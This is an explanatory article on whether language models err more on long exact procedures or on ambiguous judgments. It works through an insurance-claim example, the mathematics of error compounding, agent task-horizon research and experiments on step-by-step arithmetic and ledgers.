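# Do language models fail more on long exact procedures or on ambiguous judgment?

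## The rule of thumb and what it would mean to test it

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using statistical patterns from a very large body of text. Businesses and public bodies now use these models for office work as well as conversation. Other software, which engineers call the harness, supplies the model with documents, carries out the actions it requests (a database query, a payment, an email) and returns the results. This lets the model work through a task of a hundred steps while nobody watches, so whoever sets up the system has to decide which parts of the work a person should check.

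Many people follow a rule of thumb that machines should do work with fixed rules and people should do work that takes judgment. The rule worked well for conventional software. It is less clear whether it holds for language models, and the opposite advice is about as common.

### Two pieces of advice

The rule appears in teaching, consulting and law. Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, a unit of a course on language-model systems, has a section headed "Keep humans where judgment matters", which presents repetitive work as the thing to automate. *Which Tasks Belong to AI Before You Build Agents?*, from the software consultancy EPAM, sorts uses of language models into four tiers of autonomy. Reasoning from well-defined rules is in the top tier, where people step in only for exceptions, and high-stakes judgment is in the bottom tier, where a person leads.

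Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the country's federal bills, put the rule of thumb bluntly in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025). It told agencies that the risks of automating a decision generally grow with the human cognition the decision requires, and gave examples such as deciding whether someone is a fit and proper person or whether a course of action is in the public interest. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) keeps the examples but drops the statement about risk, and says only that decisions on objective criteria and decisions of judgment raise "different issues".

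Germany restricts automated decisions by law, not only by guidance. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedures Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (latitude in evaluating the case). Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) name the broadcasting fee notice and vehicle registration as the few practical examples so far in *Germany*, a survey of automated decisions by public bodies. Bavaria's 2022 digital act omits the ban on automating discretion and instead requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly. The European Union's AI Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks from its high-risk duties.

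The legal versions of the rule rest mainly on a concern about discretion rather than a belief about error rates. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies that also covers machine learning, repeats a principle from 2004, that systems which make decisions, rather than help an official make them, generally suit only non-discretionary decisions. The worry is that a machine with preset criteria would fetter a power that parliament wanted someone to exercise case by case, which could make the decision invalid even if most people would have agreed with it. Measuring a model's errors cannot refute this reason for keeping a person involved, but it can refute the further assumption that non-discretionary work needs little oversight.

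Some companies give the opposite advice. Microsoft's *Agent framework overview* warns developers that AI agents are poorly suited to highly structured tasks that require strict adherence to predefined rules, and says that anyone who can write a function for a task should do so. A later version reserves agents for open-ended or conversational work and recommends a workflow, with explicit control over the order of execution, when the steps are well defined. *Best practices for building agents*, from the automation company UiPath, tells customers to consider agents for steps that need judgment and to leave repeatable, rule-based steps to deterministic software. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests refund approvals and home insurance claims as good uses. These companies sell what they describe, so their pages show what customers are told but not how well it works.

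An organisation could follow both pieces of advice by having ordinary code do the calculation, a language model draft the judgment and a person approve it. The two conflict when a language model runs the procedure itself. Someone following the first would leave the model unattended for that part, while someone following the second would not have given it the procedure.

### Where the rule comes from

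Economists gave the rule its best-known form before language models existed. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked which tasks computers take over from workers. They argued that a computer, like the Jacquard loom of 1801, executes stored instructions that specify what to do at every contingency. They called a task "routine" if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, which covered most of the work of bookkeepers and cashiers. A task was "nonroutine" if nobody understood its rules well enough to put them into code, as with driving through city traffic or reading the handwriting on a cheque. They cited the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We can know more than we can tell". In US data for 1960 to 1998, they found that workers' routine tasks declined from the 1970s on, mostly in the industries that computerised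 fastest.

If "routine" means "a program can do it by following rules", then routine tasks are safe to hand to a correct program almost by definition. That guarantee comes from the program, so it no longer holds when a different kind of machine does the same bookkeeping, even though the task is still called routine. Autor and colleagues were writing about machines that follow programmed rules, and they noted that neural networks, the family that includes language models, had played little part in the computer revolution up to then.

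Two decades later, Autor himself thought the pattern had reversed. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he wrote that older computing was faultless at routine procedures and poor at anything that needs tacit knowledge, and that AI's capabilities are "precisely the inverse". He compared a conventional program to a classical performer who plays the notes on the sheet, and AI to a jazz musician. He was writing early that year about models much weaker than today's, and he argued the point without measuring it. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had language models score about 19,000 work tasks on features such as how much tacit knowledge they need and how much digital data exists for them. Management and science were the most exposed occupations and construction was among the least, and the ranking did not correlate positively with indices from before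 language models. This is evidence that older views of which work can be automated are out of date, but it provides little evidence about errors, because no model had to do any of the tasks.

The mechanism explains why exactness is not part of the package. A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

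$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The temperature $T$ controls how spread out the probabilities are. When $T$ is close to zero, the model picks the most probable token nearly every time. A spreadsheet adds a column by following the rules of arithmetic, whereas a language model that writes the sum directly chooses digits that are likely to continue the text, which are usually but not necessarily the right ones. Lowering the temperature makes the output more repeatable without making it more correct, because a model that puts the highest probability on a wrong digit will then print that digit nearly every time.

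This mechanism shows that a language model can make errors where a correct program would not, but not how often. *The AI Precision Anti-Pattern* (2025), an essay on Scrum.org, therefore goes too far when it infers from the mechanism that using a language model for any problem with a single correct answer is "a direct path to failure". Human clerks are not deterministic either, and some are very accurate. Accuracy also depends heavily on whether the model has tools. With a code interpreter, it can write a short program and have the harness run it. The arithmetic is then exact, but the model still chooses the formula and inputs.

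### One claim, two kinds of work

A long exact procedure is a task of many specified steps with one correct result. A household insurance claim can be one. Suppose a pipe has flooded a flat and the owner lists 60 damaged items. For each item, the insurer's rules require four steps: find its category, look up the yearly depreciation rate, apply the rate for the item's age, and check the result against the category's limit. A four-year-old laptop that costs €1,200 new and loses 15% of that price a year comes to €480. The insurer then adds up the 60 amounts and subtracts the owner's share of the loss and an advance payment. The claim takes about 240 steps, each with one right value.

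Before any of this, someone has to decide whether the policy covers the damage. The policy covers sudden escapes of water but excludes gradual leaks. The pipe burst, but the plumber also found corrosion and an old stain that suggests it had been dripping for weeks. Two experienced claims handlers could read the same file and clause and come to different answers. This is an ambiguous judgment because the instructions or the facts allow more than one reasonable answer.

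Length and ambiguity are separate dimensions. Here the coverage decision is short and ambiguous and the calculation is long and exact, but the same claim can also involve short exact tasks and long ambiguous ones.

| | One correct answer | Several reasonable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps | Was the policy in force on the day of the flood? | Was the leak sudden or gradual? |
| Many steps | What is the payout on the 60 items? | What is the payout, if the handler must also judge how worn each item was before the flood? |

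Practical guidance often blurs the distinction between long procedures and ambiguous judgment. EPAM, for example, puts "multi-step logic" and "ambiguous inputs" in the same cell of its row on reasoning. German lawyers have been more careful. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one reading of section 35a under which full automation requires that the measure be simple and that it involve no discretion, so a long calculation could fail the test even if it required no judgment. They also point out that a phrase such as "prevailing public interest" can put a decision beyond what an algorithm can work out, even when the official formally has no discretion.

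Procedures can also be unintentionally ambiguous. Suppose the insurer's rules tell the handler to depreciate by age but don't mention part years. A laptop aged three years and ten months is then worth €660 if the handler counts completed years, €510 by months, or €480 if the handler rounds up. This is called underspecification, which means that a goal, a piece of context or a constraint is unclear or missing. It matters for any test because a model that picks the wrong reading can calculate perfectly and still get all 60 lines wrong. If only "wrong total" is recorded, there is no way to tell a misreading from a multiplication error, and the two need different fixes.

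### Ways of counting a failure

For the payout, an evaluator can compare the model's result with an answer key, but must choose between measuring step accuracy and task accuracy. Step accuracy is the share of single steps done correctly, given the state before the step. Task accuracy is the share of whole tasks finished without any error. A model can have very high step accuracy and low task accuracy, since small chances of error accumulate over 240 steps.

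The coverage decision has no answer key, so evaluators usually ask experienced handlers and count each departure from their answer as a failure. How much such a failure means depends on how often the handlers agree with each other (inter-rater agreement). Researchers often correct this agreement for chance with a statistic called kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two handlers each accept 80% of claims, they would agree on 68% of files by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A model that matches one of them on 84% of files is doing about as well as a colleague would, though its reported failure rate may be 16%.

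A tester can also run the same file several times and compare the outputs. Where an answer key exists, the strict measure is repeat consistency, meaning success on every one of several runs (written pass^k for k runs). Coverage decisions have no key, so a tester can only check whether the runs agree. Agreement still matters, because a claimant whose money depends on which run the insurer happened to keep has a fair complaint whatever the right answer is. But it does not show that the decisions are right, since a model that rejected every claim with a corroded pipe would be perfectly consistent.

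A 10% failure rate on payouts and a 10% failure rate on coverage decisions therefore measure different things. Under an answer key, a payout that is wrong by one cent counts as a failure just as one that is wrong by €10,000 does, while a panel of experts may accept a range of answers on coverage. Failure rates also depend on the test conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends tying every reported incident rate to a specific version of the measurement set-up rather than treating it as a property of the model alone. A comparison has to name at least the model, its tools and how the evaluator counted failures.

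### Frequency, detection and harm

Suppose someone did establish, fairly, that models err more often on one kind of work. That would not yet settle where human reviewers should go, because the rule of thumb runs together how often the model errs, whether anyone notices, and how much harm follows. Leaving aside the cost of fixing the errors that people catch, the expected harm from one kind of work is roughly

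$$N \times P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{unnoticed} \mid \text{error}) \times \text{average loss},$$

with $N$ the number of cases and the loss averaged over unnoticed errors. Some invented figures show how the factors can pull apart. Out of 10,000 claims, let the model get 10% of coverage decisions wrong, let a tenth of those errors go unnoticed, and let each cost €2,000. The harm is €200,000. Let it get only 3% of payouts wrong, with nine in ten unnoticed, at €800 each. The harm is €216,000, from a task with less than a third of the error rate. Double the loss from a bad coverage decision and the order reverses.

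Payout errors may be harder to spot. An owner whose claim the insurer refuses gets a letter and has a reason to dispute it. An owner who receives €5,300 instead of €5,800, because the model applied the rate for electronics to a sofa, probably never finds out. This is a silent error, meaning that the result looks plausible and nothing flags it. Judgments produce silent errors too, since owners have no reason to complain when the insurer wrongly approves their claims. Detection also depends on whether the system signals doubt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which draws its criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, lists predictability as a separate dimension, alongside consistency, robustness and safety. A predictable system reports high confidence when it is right and passes a case on when its confidence is low. An insurer with such a system could send doubtful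 payout calculations and doubtful judgments to people.

Severity is the safety dimension in that scheme and is deliberately kept separate from frequency. Averages are a poor guide to severity because a handful of cases can account for most of the loss. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes agents' failures as heavy-tailed, with most benign and a few catastrophic. Severity also depends on scale. Both versions of the Australian drafting note list a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation, and a wrong entry in an insurer's depreciation table would produce that result.

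Some of the guidance that repeats the rule of thumb also contains other criteria that can conflict with it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks for more scrutiny where a decision could seriously harm someone and less where it is easy to reverse. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool by factors such as reversibility and financial impact. Aalto University gives its students four questions, one about judgment or accountability and three about consequences. By these criteria, it is more important to review a €40,000 transfer at the end of a purely mechanical calculation than a delicate choice of wording in a draft letter.

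Reviewers are also in short supply. The Aalto course warns that judging other people's work all day is tiring and that tired people judge badly, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe the risk that officials accept whatever the algorithm recommends. While a claims handler spends an hour on the corroded pipe, nobody checks the sofa, so the rule of thumb has to be right about both.

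## What probability theory predicts for slips and misreadings

A wrong payout for the flooded flat can come from a slip, where the model applies the right rule but writes down a wrong value (say €170 for 15% of €1,200), or from a misreading, where it misinterprets a rule, such as the one about part years. A long procedure has hundreds of steps where the model could slip. A judgment may have only one point where it could misread, but an error there is much more likely than a slip at any single step. Simple probability theory is enough to compare the two if its assumptions roughly hold.

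### How small errors add up

Let $p$ be the model's step accuracy. Assume for now that $p$ is the same at every step, that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, and that nobody repairs errors. The model then gets two steps right with probability $p^2$, three with probability $p^3$, and a whole task of $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{no error in } n \text{ steps}) = p^n.$$

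At a step accuracy of $p = 0.99$, a model completes a 100-step task correctly 37% of the time. The insurance claim has about 240 steps, so the model would get 9% of payouts right. At $p = 0.999$, it would get 79% right. To reach 99%, it would need a step accuracy of about 0.99996, or one slip in roughly 24,000 steps.

Setting $p^n$ equal to a chosen success level $s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

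$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success level of 50%, the horizon is 69 steps when step accuracy $p$ is 0.99 and 693 steps when it is 0.999. Cutting the slip rate by a factor of ten makes the horizon about ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and conclude that a gain that looks negligible on a short test can let a model complete far longer tasks. The formula is less encouraging when high reliability is needed, because a model with a step accuracy of 0.999 has a 99% horizon of only about 10 steps.

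### What happens when the assumptions fail

Assuming a constant error rate is the least worrying of the assumptions if the rate merely varies from step to step. Suppose the model always gets 90 of 100 steps right and gets each of the other ten right 90% of the time. The average step accuracy is still 99%, and task accuracy is 35% instead of the 37% expected with a constant rate. A trend in the error rate matters more. If the rate climbs during the task, step accuracy measured on short tasks will make long tasks look safer than they are, and if it falls, they will look more dangerous. Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate climbed, partly because of self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its earlier errors are in its context.

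The formula underestimates accuracy on whole tasks when errors cluster in the same tasks. If half of all claims come with clean invoices, on which the model never slips, and half with blurry scans, on which its step accuracy is 98%, the average step accuracy is again 99%. But the model now gets 57% of 100-step claims right, because many of the errors fall in claims that already contain one.

The formula is also too pessimistic when a system can repair its errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track at each step. If the system leaves the track with probability 1% and returns with probability 20% (invented figures), the chance of being on track settles at about 95%, however long the task is. Miranda has in mind systems with a hard checker,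 such as software that accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical proof. An insurer's running total has no such checker by default. A wrong addition still produces a plausible-looking total, and if the harness has already sent the payment, a later correction can't stop it.

### LeCun's argument that errors must compound

The best-known use of the formula is an argument that today's language models can never be made reliable. In the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024) let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

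LeCun has acknowledged the weak point in his argument, which is the assumption that errors are independent. He called it "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that later slides state it next to the formula. The podcast's host objected that training data mostly contains true statements, which might move an answer back towards the truth after an error. LeCun replied that people can ask far more things than any training set covers. His reply gives a reason to expect a large $e$ on unusual questions, but it does not show that a model stays wrong after it makes an error.

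The formula also doesn't determine the size of $e$. A model that gets a 5,000-token calculation right half the time has an $e$ of about 0.014% under the formula. Such a model will still fail if answers get long enough, but perhaps only at lengths that nobody needs. The conclusion that models are "doomed" therefore applies to answers of unlimited length, which an insurer's claims don't require.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens carry almost no risk. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context, and they give these key tokens an error rate of their own:

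$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of key tokens, and $e_{\text{non}}$, the error rate on the rest, is close to zero. If 90 of a text's 1,000 tokens are key and only those have a 1% error rate, the whole text is correct 40% of the time. With a 1% error rate on every token, it would be correct 0.004% of the time. They also expect $k$ to grow more slowly than the text, because even a book depends on a limited number of decisions. They assembled the argument from other people's results and have not fitted the formula to success rates at different lengths.

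Their reply works better for essays than for ledgers. An insurance claim with 120 damaged items has twice as many prices, rates and ages as one with 60, and an error in any of them can make the total wrong. For a long exact procedure, $k$ grows in proportion to the length, so the compounding formula applies again, with steps in place of tokens.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept that errors compound but think this is the lesser problem. If a model is accurate at each single step, other software can fix failures in execution by checking the steps, backing up after an error and trying again. They worry more about models that never learned an accurate step. In their example, several paths lead out from the centre of a map, and the model has to write down the path to a named end point. The first move requires looking ahead, but every later move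 is a simple lookup. During ordinary training the model sees the correct beginning of each answer, so it can learn the lookups without ever learning to choose the path. Two different model architectures failed this task in their experiments, although training on several future tokens at once helped in some settings. Nearly all the risk in this task is at the first move, so an error rate averaged over all steps would hide it.

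Only part of LeCun's argument holds up. A procedure that has no checks, and in which every step matters, will fail more often the longer it gets. How quickly the failure rate rises has to be measured.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR ran AI agents on mostly technical tasks and found that they succeeded less often on tasks that take humans longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) explains this decline with a simple rule, that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Survival analysts call this a constant hazard. It is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one working day would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

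Under the constant-hazard rule, the 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio of 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise. Across models, METR found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, while the rule predicts about three times shorter. Ord judged that an exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's own curve with one parameter fewer, but said that a formal comparison was still needed. If the rule held at very high success rates, the 99% horizon would be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

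Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where the prediction is less than 1%. Perhaps people are better than models at repairing their mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the human curve combines people of different ability, which by itself flattens a curve.

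In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model after a new analysis of METR's data fitted a Weibull survival curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$. The hazard is constant when $k = 1$ and falls over time when $k < 1$. The fitted values of $k$ clustered around 0.6 for agents and were about 0.37 for humans. Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard with the same 50% horizon means more failures on short tasks and fewer on very long ones.

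By contrast, Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that the constant-rate formula "does not fit the empirical data well". They tested three reasoning models from 2025 on eight kinds of repetitive exact task, such as arithmetic and reversing a list, using about 200,000 prompts in all. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens, build up with length until they cross a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token. Accuracy therefore stays near 100% as length first increases, and then drops. In the simplest case, their formula for accuracy is $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$, where $c$ is the length and $r$ a noise rate. Their curve fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one.

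The three curves disagree most about short tasks, even when all of them have the same 50% horizon:

| Task length as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ | Threshold curve, simplest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% | almost 100% |
| One third | 79% | 70% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 16% |

Under the threshold curve, a model that makes no errors in an insurer's trial on 20-item claims could still be much less reliable on 60-item claims. Reliable work falls in the top rows of the table, where there is the least data. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's own curve does, and that the data don't show which curve is right.

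### Hard tasks or growing risk?

The hazard in METR's data may only appear to fall. In the earlier example of clean and blurry claims, the model gets 57% of claims through the first 100 steps and 90% of the remaining claims through the next 100. The risk within each claim never changes, but it seems to fall sharply because the blurry claims fail early and mostly clean ones remain. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a Weibull curve of success against task length with $k$ below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, because tasks also differ in difficulty.

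Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish the explanations. If the hazard is constant within a task, succeeding twice on a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once on a comparable two-hour task. If the hazard rises, succeeding twice on the short task should be more likely. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. For some of the strongest models, the estimates suggested that it rises. The comparison assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

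Zhao then tested that assumption. The small open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of calculations, at each step multiplying the previous result by one listed number and adding another. Each of 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Over eight runs of each version, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap at 48 and 96 steps.

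Step accuracy therefore depends on how much work surrounds the step, as well as on the model and the step itself, at least for two small models on one artificial task. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of a short task. An insurer could try the same by splitting a 60-item claim into batches, but someone or something has to verify each subtotal before the next batch uses it.

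### A judgment as a fork

The coverage decision has no 240 steps over which errors could accumulate. A simple way to model it is as one fork in the road, at which the system takes the intended reading with probability $q$. The long procedure and the judgment are equally risky when $p^n = q$, which gives a break-even length of

$$n^* = \frac{\ln q}{\ln p}.$$

If the system takes the intended reading 70% of the time, a procedure becomes more likely to fail than the judgment at about 36 steps when step accuracy is 0.99, and at about 357 steps when it is 0.999.

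| Chance of the intended reading | Break-even at $p = 0.99$ | Break-even at $p = 0.999$ | Break-even at $p = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 steps | 106 steps | 1,054 steps |
| 70% | 36 steps | 357 steps | 3,567 steps |
| 50% | 69 steps | 693 steps | 6,932 steps |

If each step has a probability $p = 0.99$ of being correct, the 240-step payout calculation succeeds 9% of the time, so it is far riskier than an ambiguous judgment with a 70% chance of success. At $p = 0.999$, it succeeds 79% of the time and is somewhat safer than the judgment. Neither kind of work is riskier in general. A better model, a calculator, a clearer policy clause or a longer list of damaged items can change which is riskier.

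The fork is a crude model of judgment because it only applies if somebody intended one reading. Where experienced handlers disagree, $q$ only measures how often the system agrees with whichever handler the evaluator asked. An average of 70% can also combine very different cases, such as many obvious claims and a few that the system nearly always gets wrong.

Forks also occur inside procedures. The rule about part years is one, and it affects every item in a claim. Suppose the model picks the intended reading in 70% of claims and never slips. Then 70% of payouts are right. An evaluator who checked only single items would also find 70% of them right, but if they treated the items as independent, they would predict a payout accuracy of $0.7^{60}$, which is practically zero. Each additional fork lowers the chance of a correct payout. With five independent forks, each read as intended 90% of the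 time, the model has a 59% chance of reading them all as intended, even if it never slips.

### Why a vote removes slips and keeps misreadings

One cheap defence is to have the model do the work three times and take the majority answer. Suppose it slips on 1% of steps and the three attempts are independent. At least two of them are wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

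or about 0.03%. The true figure for wrong majorities is lower still, because two wrong attempts often produce two different wrong numbers. Voting at every step would stretch the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300 and raise the share of correct 240-step payouts from 9% to 93%.

The vote has to happen at each step, with all three attempts starting from the same agreed value. If the insurer instead runs the whole claim three times and compares the totals, a majority is right only about 2% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Most runs contain a slip somewhere, so it is rare for two of the three totals to be correct. Comparing totals helps only when a single run is right more than half the time. At $p = 0.999$, it raises the success rate from 79% to 88%.

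Voting cannot correct a misreading that all three attempts share. If the wording of the rule leads the model to count completed years every time, every attempt gives the same wrong answer, and adding more attempts does not help. Even in the most favourable case, where the model chooses its reading independently on each attempt, voting helps little. With a 70% chance of the intended reading, the majority is right 78% of the time, so the failure rate falls from 30% to 22%, while the same vote cuts slips by a factor of more than thirty. If the chance of the intended reading is 40%, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer to 35%.

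Arbuzov and colleagues describe the same contrast as one between idiosyncratic errors, which differ from attempt to attempt, and systematic errors, which do not. They acknowledge that there is no known way to tell in advance which kind a task will produce. The distinction also does not exactly match the one between procedures and judgments, since a model that has learned a wrong depreciation formula will repeat it as consistently as any misreading. METR's data suggest that repeated runs of a task often have the same outcome. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Some tasks are easy or hard for a given model, and voting cannot correct its failures on the hard ones.

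Repetition can still help with judgments by showing which cases the model reads inconsistently. If the model picks its reading independently each time, with a 70% chance of the intended one, three attempts will disagree in 63% of cases, and the insurer can send those to a person. If all the attempts share a misreading, they won't disagree, so this method won't flag the case.

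## Controlled tests of step-by-step computation

To measure errors in execution separately from misreadings of the task, experimenters give a model the complete procedure and all the data. Most of these experiments also withhold calculators and code interpreters, so the model must do the work itself.

### A running total

Sinha and colleagues used a long but very simple procedure. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "chair" (34) and "bread" (−12), the correct totals are 34 and then 22. The model doesn't need to recall any facts or decide what to do next.

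The researchers tested open models of several sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to give each answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Larger models lasted for more turns, but the task accuracy of even the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them.

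Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on. Carrying forward a wrong total can't explain this, because the measure counts correct addition to a wrong total as correct. The cause could be the growing length of the text or the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline since the first turn when the history is entirely correct must come from length, and any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors.

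Both effects appeared. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so scale had largely solved the problem of length, at least up to that point. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors, which is evidence for self-conditioning. The researchers suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more of them.

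The importance of self-conditioning in practical work is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. The effect is also not universal. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of long addition, found that some models made one type of carrying error independently at each position, as the simple compounding formula assumes.

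### Errors that persist in a ledger

Self-conditioning makes new errors more likely, and an old error can also survive because later steps build on it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this with a ledger of 400 records. The small open model Qwen3-8B processed the records one at a time, without reasoning first. For each record, the model wrote a running count, copied a code and added two numbers, or flagged the record if its code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, the count was right at all 8,000 steps. The error rate for spotting duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, when some repeated codes were much further back.

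Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. The perfect record had depended on the previous number being right. When the harness put the correct count at the start of every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

Other additions to the prompt hurt performance. Irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in every run. A list of the codes already seen did the same, although it reduced errors on duplicates. Repeating the ledger's rules before each record led to errors on duplicates within 25 steps in all eight runs. An insurer that pastes the policy rules into every step as a precaution could therefore make a small model less reliable.

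Errors carried over from earlier steps can outnumber new ones. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) analyzes one run of a 64-step summing task in which 19 steps were wrong because the model lacked a value it needed, and 26 because they used an earlier wrong result. None were wrong because of an arithmetic mistake.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded these models for correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to the old answers.

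Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. The researchers gave each model a whole list of words at once and measured the longest list it could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, it would get a 240-step insurance claim right about 98% of the time, provided the steps were as easy as these.

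Those results are from 2025, but two benchmarks from late 2026 suggest that newer models are still less accurate on longer tasks, though these tasks are messier and involve writing and running code. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides command-line tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash about 74%. Over six segments, the gap widened to 47% against 16%, almost exactly as the compounding formula predicts. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which has models build working 3D scenes in code, GPT-6 Astra's scores at 13 stages were roughly a fifth of its scores on short tasks. The decline was much smaller when the same model ran inside Codex CLI, a coding harness. Neither benchmark isolates slips, since a run can also fail because of a bad design or a misunderstood goal.

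### Skipped steps and missing answers

A running total needs only the latest value, but many procedures also use older results. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, wrote 55,000 arithmetic procedures with 5 to 95 steps. In one short procedure, the model starts with two numbers. It must add them, subtract the second number from the result, divide by the second number, multiply by the first result, and subtract the second result. If the numbers are 4 and 2, the five results are 6, 4, 2, 12 and 8. The last step uses the result from three steps earlier.

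The 15 models tested were open-weight, had between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, and had no access to tools. None were leading commercial models. The main measure was whether the model's first answer was correct.

| Average across models | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 63% | 20% |
| Share of the procedure done before the first error (ten models that usually showed their steps) | 89% | 28% |
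| First errors that involve a wrong value or a skipped step, rather than bad arithmetic (same ten models) | 23% | 36% |
| Wrong results that contain no readable answer | 29% | 43% |

The averages combine very different results across models and procedures. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. If every step carried the same risk of error, it would have fallen almost to zero. Some models failed at nearly every length, and accuracy was 35 percentage points higher on procedures with only addition or subtraction than on those with only multiplication or division. Repeated multiplication can produce enormous numbers, which accounts for part of the difficulty. But even when all values stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 60% to 34% as the procedures got longer.

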